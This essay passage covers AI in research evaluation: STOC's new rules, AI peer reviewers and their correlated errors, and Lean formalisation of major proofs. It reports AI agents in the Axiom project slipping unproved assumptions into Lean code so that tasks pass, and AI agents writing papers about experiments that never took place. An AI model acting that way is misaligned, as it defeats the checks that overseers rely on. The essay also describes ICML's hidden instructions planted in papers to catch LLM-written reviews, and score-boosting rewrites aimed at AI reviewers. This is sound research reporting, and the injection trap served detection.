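The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's two leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. It settled on these rules:

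- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly.
- At least one author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but must disclose how.

The committee calls the rules experiments. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC received 1,665. The five-paper limit may have helped, since STOC might have received many more without it, but reviewers still have twice as much to read.

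The video is the most direct test of understanding. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on two theorists' blog, welcomes the extra effort this requires of people who generate papers from a few prompts. It also warns that judging talks could hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse.

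Understanding a paper is also different from being right. Liebig could have given an excellent talk about his mistaken theory of muscle, and a proof can be correct even if its authors could never explain it. The video is more useful for handling criticism after publication. Authors who understand their work can say whether an objection is fatal, instead of having to pass it on to the AI.

The rule on names can also bias reviewers. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But Kuhle mentions an experiment in which referees judged the same paper with different authors listed or none. When it listed only a Nobel laureate, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 65 per cent when it listed only a junior co-author. Posting submissions publicly partly makes up for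 this, since outsiders can look for mistakes in a famous author's paper before the committee accepts it.

Conference rules do little about the incentive to write so many papers, which comes largely from hiring and promotion. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

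In the model by Duede and colleagues, researchers cut optional work short to start another paper. If only three papers count, a fourth helps them much less, and they do better to spend the time improving their best three. A candidate could still generate thirty papers and submit the three most impressive, but would then have to explain them in person.

Limits of this kind are already common in Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders judge an applicant's record by the few publications attached to the application, and that the UK applies the same principle when it evaluates universities. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. These practices began for reasons unrelated to AI, mainly dissatisfaction with counting publications.

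Committees may still have trouble finding out what a candidate contributed. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show how much each person contributed. Fortnow expects that once committees start to judge people by their use of AI, people will word their disclosures of it carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters used to help, but Fortnow suspects that AI now writes many of those too.

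## Can AI reviewers do the work of human disagreement?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists, usually unpaid, to look for mistakes in a paper, judge its importance and recommend whether to publish it. These reviewers often disagree, which is useful when one notices a flaw that the others missed. AI reviewers are language models that now do similar work for less than a dollar a paper. But if they all miss the same flaws, a second or third reviewer adds little.

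### How much human reviewers disagree

The best measurements come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results of both experiments:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
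|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the committees in 2021 had chosen at random, they would have rejected 77 per cent of each other's picks, so the reviewers' judgments had something in common, but not much. They agreed least about the best papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

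Most of this disagreement is probably about merit. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, trace the 2014 result to reviewers' subjective judgments. In 2021, even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that nobody can verify a paper's novelty or importance when the decision is due, and reviewers can verify its soundness only in part.

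Soundness matters most for correcting errors, and human reviewers often miss problems with it. The 2021 organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered them fatally flawed. Without a second committee, those papers would presumably have got through. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error deliberately inserted into a paper.

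### How overload feeds on itself

Reviewers also have more to read. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that the 2026 conference needed about 184,000 hours of expert work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review.

The damage can go beyond tired reviewers. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models how authors screen their own work. Authors who expect a rejection usually don't submit to a top journal, because submitting takes effort and delays publication elsewhere. In the model, an author gains *v* from publishing in the top journal and loses *c* in effort and delay by submitting, so an author submits when the chance of acceptance is at least *c* ÷ *v*. The journal has room for a fixed share of all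 papers and sets its standard to fill that space.

Suppose that submitting costs a fifth of what publication is worth, and the journal has room for a fifth of all papers. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that authors know exactly how good their papers are. Review noise is the typical size of a reviewer's error, compared with the typical difference in quality between papers:

| Review noise | Share of all papers submitted | Share of submissions accepted |
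|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| Half as large as differences in quality | 33% | 60% |
| Equally large | 44% | 46% |
| Twice as large | 57% | 35% |

If reviewers were perfect, only authors who were certain to succeed would submit. As reviews get noisier, weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit. To get the extra papers reviewed, editors overwork their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, which makes reviews noisier and attracts still more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross expect this loop to settle at a high reviewing load rather than continue until everyone submits everything.

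Having many journals makes the loop worse, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, which takes up more reviewers' time. In the single-journal version of the model, everyone benefits when editors reject weak papers without review. But when journals share a pool of reviewers, each journal gets the full benefit of an extra review and bears only part of the extra burden on reviewers, so they all ask for too many reviews.

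The model has a fixed supply of papers, but AI is increasing it. AI could also provide nearly unlimited reviewing, which would break the loop if the reviews were accurate enough to discourage weak submissions.

### A review for every paper

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

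The system used a language model to examine each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run small programs to test mathematics and code, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews were ready in less than a day.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantages were in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews did worse: they put more emphasis on minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more bad advice.

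Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because those reviews gave no scores and so could not get a paper rejected. A survey measures whether people found a criticism convincing, and a criticism can be convincing even if the problem it describes is invented.

Committee members saw AI and human review as complementary. About 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. Some of the others may have had no reason to change their view, but an AI reviewer can also find a real error without persuading anyone to act on it.

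### Better criticism and more overlap

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

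On a combined measure of all three, the AI model GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored about the same as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

One of the papers presented a faster way to simulate molecules. A human reviewer asked for a comparison with an established method and suggested a new application. An AI reviewer read the paper's code and noticed that the central calculation had no safeguard for cases where two of its inputs were almost identical. It tested such a case, and the program crashed. Few human reviewers have time to test code this way.

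Kim, Yoon and colleagues also list sixteen weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the human reviewers did not. Three of these account for most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers often didn't know the conventions of a small specialism, lost track of material spread over several files, and exaggerated minor problems.

About 26 per cent of the AI criticisms raised problems that no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another by 21.0 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the human reviewers. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made nearly nine on average. If they were also limited to five, they might concentrate on the most obvious problems and overlap more.

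All of these papers were eventually published, so the sample leaves out those that reviewers rejected for a fatal error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) covers some of that gap with a benchmark of planted errors. The team inserted 357 errors into recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, from small slips to conclusions that contradicted the cited source, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The best found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on the unaltered papers.

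Detection rates varied widely between systems. Given the same one-sentence request to review an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent. Two small models trained on conference reviews found almost nothing, even in machine learning papers. In astrophysics, misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch. The system that caught the most of them retrieved and read the cited papers, but still found only 47 per cent. AI models inserted the errors and judged whether the reviewers had found them, and errors that occur naturally may be harder to spot.

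### How many opinions are four reviews worth?

Overlap matters because people treat agreement between reviewers as evidence. Suppose that *n* reviewers score a paper and their errors are typically the same size. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the scores divides the variance of the error (its average square) by *n*, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If every pair of errors has a correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as that. The panel is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

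effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation of errors | 4 reviewers count as | 10 reviewers count as | Upper limit, however many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of a hundred people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The correlation depends on the task and the models, so it could be different in peer review. *Agreement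 Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 for ten other AI judges on a different task, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

The correlation in this formula is between reviewers' errors, not their scores. Good reviewers agree about real faults, so their scores can be highly correlated even if their errors are not. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that reviewers' errors are unrelated when they fitted a model to the NeurIPS experiments. In that model, any two reviewers' scores still have a correlation of about 0.29, because both depend on the quality of the paper.

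Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. At another conference, the correlation between human reviewers was 0.29. If AI reviewers agreed only because they saw the same merits as people, the correlation between AI and human scores should be about the square root of 0.49 × 0.29, or 0.38. Even if the correlation between human reviewers were only 0.1, the expected figure would be 0.22. The AI reviewers therefore seem to share something that human reviewers do not, which may be a common error or a real quality that people overlook. Researchers could help settle this by planting errors in papers and checking whether different reviewers miss the same ones.

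Baumann and colleagues also compared all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21 per cent of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the closest possible match. Pairs of reviews of different papers scored 0.486 on average when both were classified as AI-generated, and 0.467 among the rest.

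That difference is small, but it was much larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 of the papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers scored 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent. This suggests that many AI comments are questions that suit almost any paper, though similar wording doesn't prove that the reviewers missed the same errors.

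### Raising the score without improving the paper

Authors can take advantage of tastes that AI reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues gave language models the 60 papers, each with an AI review, and asked for rewrites. They tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the rewrites. On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

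Most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". Some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Conferences generally allow authors to polish their writing with AI, so an author could make many of these changes without breaking a rule.

An increase of 0.45 points is modest, but it could matter for a paper close to the acceptance line. The researchers did not test whether the rewrites would also have impressed human reviewers, who can also be swayed by style. In an earlier experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, people judged reviews better when someone had lengthened them without adding anything useful.

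Human reviewers have different weaknesses, however, so an author who knows how to please one may annoy the next. If every conference used similar AI reviewers, the same method of rewriting papers could get better reviews at all of them. AAAI-26 avoided part of this problem by asking its AI reviewer for criticisms but no score.

More serious deception can also get past AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82 per cent of them, and some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. Human reviewers who see only the manuscript can also miss a fabrication. Liu, Wang and colleagues also describe another study, in which an audit of AI-generated research was right 54 per cent of the time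 when it used only the finished paper, and 82 per cent when it could also examine records of how the work was done. Asking for those records may therefore help more than adding another reviewer who sees only the paper.

### What happened when ICML made rules

Many human reviewers already use AI, whether or not their conference allows it. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to accommodate both supporters and opponents of AI use with two policies. Policy A barred reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

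Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that a single rule would have alienated a large part of the field. Submitting authors could insist on Policy A, and reviewers stated which policy they would accept. Authors insisted on Policy A for 29 per cent of main-track papers. Only 16 per cent of reviewers preferred it, but half were happy with either policy.

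To catch violations of Policy A, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's file, invisible to human readers, for a language model to include two phrases in its answer. The phrases were chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and copied the AI's answer would submit a review containing both. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person checked every flagged review.

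*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved. But the trap was public knowledge for most of the review period, and it caught only people who copied LLM output carelessly.

A randomised experiment and an anonymous survey give a fuller picture. Among papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the organisers moved a random tenth to Policy A. The last two rows compare these groups, while the others cover the wider conference:

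| | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who said they used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |

The detector can mistake polished human writing for AI, but the survey alone suggests that violations were far more common than the 1.5 per cent of Policy A reviews that the trap caught. The survey excluded reviewers who had already been caught.

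The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues think widespread rule-breaking cannot fully explain this, because AI use differed greatly between the groups. There was also no sign that AI help made reviewers' errors more alike. More similar errors would have cancelled out less within each panel, so papers' average scores would probably have varied more. Instead, they varied slightly less under Policy B. This is reassuring about limited AI help, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI wrote every review.

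Reviewers who secretly delegate a review to AI bypass peer review, because no human reviewer wrote the review or perhaps even thought about it. The people making the final decision may assume that four reviews are four separate opinions. Suppose two of the reviews come from similar AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, while the errors of every other pair have a correlation of 0.1. The four reviews are then worth 2.6 independent opinions, compared with 3.1 if every pair had a correlation of 0.1. ICLR's 2026 rules let reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. A disclosure rule is no easier to enforce than a ban, but it gives honest reviewers no reason to hide their use of AI.

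### An added reviewer or a replacement?

The case for replacing human reviewers is stronger than it was a few years ago. Human panels reject half of the papers that other panels accept, and reviewing takes up years of researchers' time. The best AI reviewer in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues made better criticisms than the best human reviewer, and developers have released stronger models since.

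But a high score for each review does not make a good panel. Take three human reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, and suppose that AI reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with theirs and 0.6 with one another. If each reviewer's score counts equally, the panels compare as follows:

| Panel | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2.5 |
| 3 humans and 1 AI | 3.1 |
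| 3 humans and 2 AIs | 3.1 |
| 3 humans and 3 AIs | 3.0 |
| 3 AIs | 1.4 |

The first AI reviewer helps about as much as a fourth human. The second adds almost nothing, and the third makes the panel slightly worse because half the average now comes from AIs that share errors. These correlations are assumptions, and the calculation treats all reviewers as equally accurate. If AI reviewers made much smaller errors than people, an all-AI panel could still be more accurate. The formula also describes average scores, but a single reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can be enough to decide a review. An AI reviewer that raises problems no human mentioned is therefore an especially valuable addition.

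Replacing human reviewers with AI would also affect which ideas get funded or published. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but the AI model GPT-4o was not. That model is old, and novel proposals are not always good. Still, a field that needs some people to pursue unlikely ideas would suffer if every journal used a reviewer with the same preference for familiar ones.

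Adding AI reviews also gives people more to read without reducing anyone's workload. Arbuzov and colleagues propose using AI to screen out badly written or plainly unsound papers, after which human readers rank short summaries and fully review only the best. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six. It would take 3.8 without the AI screening, so most of the saving comes from reorganising the human work. Saving time is therefore a weak reason for conferences to let an AI reject papers, though the simulation cannot show how much unsound work the screening would stop.

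Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the AI review first, because they may repeat its points and stop looking for others. Conferences could prevent this by withholding the AI review until reviewers have submitted their own. Baumann and colleagues describe two trials in 2026 that are testing different arrangements. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with free use of it or with structured help, and senior reviewers assess the results without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, who then say whether the criticisms were accurate.

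## Where can a machine prove that an argument is wrong?

In mathematics, a program can sometimes settle whether an argument holds, whereas a reviewer, human or AI, can only give an opinion. The best evidence that AI speeds up correction therefore comes from mathematics.

### Eleven years for four colours

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, even if countries that share a border must have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake.

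Suppose only one country is still blank, and its five neighbours use all four colours, with red appearing twice. Kempe freed up red by turning one red neighbour yellow and the other green. Each time, he swapped red with the new colour throughout a connected chain of countries, so that adjacent countries would still have different colours. Either swap is safe alone, but Heawood drew a map where doing both turned two adjacent countries red.

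The four-colour theorem was still true. Heawood used part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof for four in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand.

A mistake in mathematics can survive for eleven years, even though anyone can check the reasoning with a pencil. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who had found errors in his own published work, thought that people rarely check a difficult argument line by line if they trust its author and have seen similar arguments succeed.

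### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step of an argument written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. In Lean, the best-known one, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof for the program to check. Kempe would have had to prove in Lean that the second swap was still safe after the first, which is false.

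When Lean rejects a proof, the argument may still be sound, because the author may have left out only an easy step. To show that a step is wrong, one needs a counterexample, like Heawood's map, or a contradiction. But people, and now AI systems, often find a counterexample while trying to fill a gap.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that omits the word "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

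Readers can also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who takes the presence of code as proof of the main result has bypassed the check. Three papers that came without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean itself has also had faults, including a bug that could in principle have let it accept a false proof.

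Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a deliberately bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. It factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The Lean proof therefore showed that the claim was true, but the written proof still contained the error.

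Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper, for example, is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. The researchers do not claim the written proof is wrong, and Lean has verified the theorem. But mathematicians who want to borrow a method will usually read the paper, and an error there could spread to their work.

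### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

The largest test so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

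Proving that nothing is missing from the list of finite simple groups took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and more than 500 articles. The proof is usually estimated at 15,000 pages, though Scientific American notes that some put it closer to 10,000. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

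Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. On average, the agents formalized about 625 pages of the original proof a day.

Human teams have been far slower. Fifteen people needed six years to formalise one early part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original proof is 255 pages long. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three related ones in about seven months of 2026, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). Axiom took only 24 days partly because its agents could build on existing formal libraries.

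Most of the errors the work exposed were minor: misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. ifeng's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology article, describes one in the work that had filled the gap in 2004. Aschbacher and Smith had claimed that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 and the other would have to be 2. Replacing "equal" with an inequality repaired the claim. However, a later argument had relied on the equality, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

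The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, an important step in the classification. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always leads to groups in the same family, and forty years later the agents found a case where it does not. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but Walter's proof was flawed, as Kempe's was. Axiom consulted two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and based a new proof on a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976.

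None of the errors overturned the classification. That is good evidence that the older ways of checking mathematics work, at least for a result that so many experts had used. It is also a reason not to expect formalisation to refute many famous theorems. Formalisation is more useful for work that few people have read.

Early in the project, according to ifeng, some of the agents made their tasks easier by slipping in unproved assumptions. Lean accepted the results because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines.

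People also have to check that the final statement is the right one. Xena estimates that it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them is demanding, but far less work than reading 15,000 pages. As of November 2026, Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the theorem would probably have been false, because a real simple group would have been missing from the list.

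Corrections also spread faster in a formal library. If somebody changes a basic theorem, Lean has to recheck everything that depends on it, and it immediately rejects any proof that no longer works. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) provides a map of these dependencies. By contrast, authors kept citing the omega-3 trial long after its retraction. But the recheck covers only what is in the library, so an ordinary paper that relies on a faulty lemma stays uncorrected until somebody notices.

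In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only 17 million lines of Lean code. On the same day, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that once experts had confirmed that the code worked, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. Nobody can hope to read all of it, but a successful check of the code would be a much better reason to believe it than Kempe's readers had for accepting his proof, which they could have checked but did not.

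### Mistakes in ordinary papers

Hardly any research comes with a formal proof. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language model GPT-5 could find mistakes in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the machine-learning journal TMLR. They told it to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty derivations and figures that contradicted the text, and to ignore matters of taste. They then ran the same model a second time to try to remove false alarms.

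The researchers then examined all 316 mistakes the system had reported in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. Some of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong.

To measure how much the system missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The system found 60 per cent of them. GPT-5 is now an old model, and some newer AI reviewers have found a larger share of planted errors in other tests.

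The number of reported mistakes per paper rose at all three venues:

| | Earliest papers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

These are the system's own reports, and nobody checked whether its false alarms were equally common in every year. Longer appendices do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the system read only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. The rise is consistent with the worry that researchers under pressure leave more work unfinished, but it began before many of them were writing with AI.

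The human checkers classed 86 of the 263 mistakes as substantive, meaning they could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. In one paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

Another substantive mistake shows how people and machines can divide the work. A 2021 paper contained a theorem about a method that turns a network into a collection of numbers. The theorem stated that, under certain conditions, two different networks never produce the same collection. GPT-5 identified a step in the proof that did not follow, and a human checker then proved that the theorem was false. In one counterexample, the first network has two unconnected points labelled 0 and 2, and the second has two unconnected points labelled 1 and 3. The method computes a new label for each point and pools the old and new labels. The theorem allows the method to turn 0 and 2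 into 1 and 3, and 1 and 3 into 0 and 2, so both networks can produce the same collection of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The system also suggested fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes. The researchers judged 157 of these fixes correct, which is 75.8 per cent of the fixes and 65 per cent of the mistakes. The 33 mistakes left without a fix were often contradictions that would have required substantial rewriting.

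Checking a paper cost less than 50 cents, so the whole search cost at most $1,250. Human attention is the scarcer resource. At an average of 4.66 reports per paper, the system produced about 11,650 reports, and if precision was the same throughout, nearly 2,000 of them were false alarms. People have to identify these and persuade authors and journals to act on the rest. The research on failed replications shows that even a well-publicised problem may do little to change what people cite.

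A model that reads only the finished paper also cannot see what the authors left out. Checking the arithmetic in Christopher Chabris's study of chess masters would not have revealed how many rules for discarding data he and his co-author had tried.

### A contradiction in Gödel's argument for God

Philosophers rarely write in a formal language, but some of their arguments are precise enough for a machine to examine. Researchers in computational metaphysics study such arguments with theorem provers, programs that search for proofs instead of only checking them.

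The logician Kurt Gödel left a manuscript, dated 1970, with an argument that God necessarily exists. It starts from axioms about "positive" properties and defines God as a being that has all of them. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the axioms to a theorem prover called LEO-II, which found that they contradict one another. The proof is short once somebody has put it into words:

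1. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings with it every property the thing has.
2. Nothing can be different from itself. It is therefore trivially true that anything different from itself would have every property, which makes "being different from itself" an essence of everything.
3. On Gödel's definition, a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must apply to something.
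4. Gödel assumed that necessary existence is a positive property, and his other axioms imply that every positive property could apply to something. There could therefore be a thing that exists necessarily.
5. If there were, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

Contradictory axioms imply every statement, including that God does not exist, so the original argument does not support its conclusion. The contradiction had gone unnoticed for 43 years, perhaps partly because most philosophers discussed a version by the logician Dana Scott. He added that a thing must have its essence, which blocks the second step. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also used computers to confirm that Scott's axioms are consistent and that God's existence follows from them.

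The dispute is then about the axioms. Howard Sobel showed in 1987 that they also imply that everything true is necessarily true, so that nothing could have happened differently. Most philosophers take this as a reason to reject at least one axiom, but a determinist might welcome the conclusion. A theorem prover can confirm Sobel's result, but it can't determine which axiom to give up.

The eleventh-century monk Anselm argued that God, whom he described as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, must exist. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta wrote a formal version of his argument with three premises. In 2011 they reported that a theorem-proving program, Prover9, had derived the conclusion from only one: if that than which nothing greater can be conceived does not exist, then something greater than it can be conceived. By definition, nothing greater than it can be conceived, so it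 must exist.

The simpler version makes it easier to see what a sceptic should deny. In the logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta used, nothing can be greater than "it" unless the description of "it" picks something out. The one remaining premise therefore implies that there is such a thing to conceive of, which used to be a separate premise. Anyone who doubted the separate premise has the same reason to doubt the remaining one, so the shorter argument that Prover9 found should not convince more people.

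### Which errors a machine can settle

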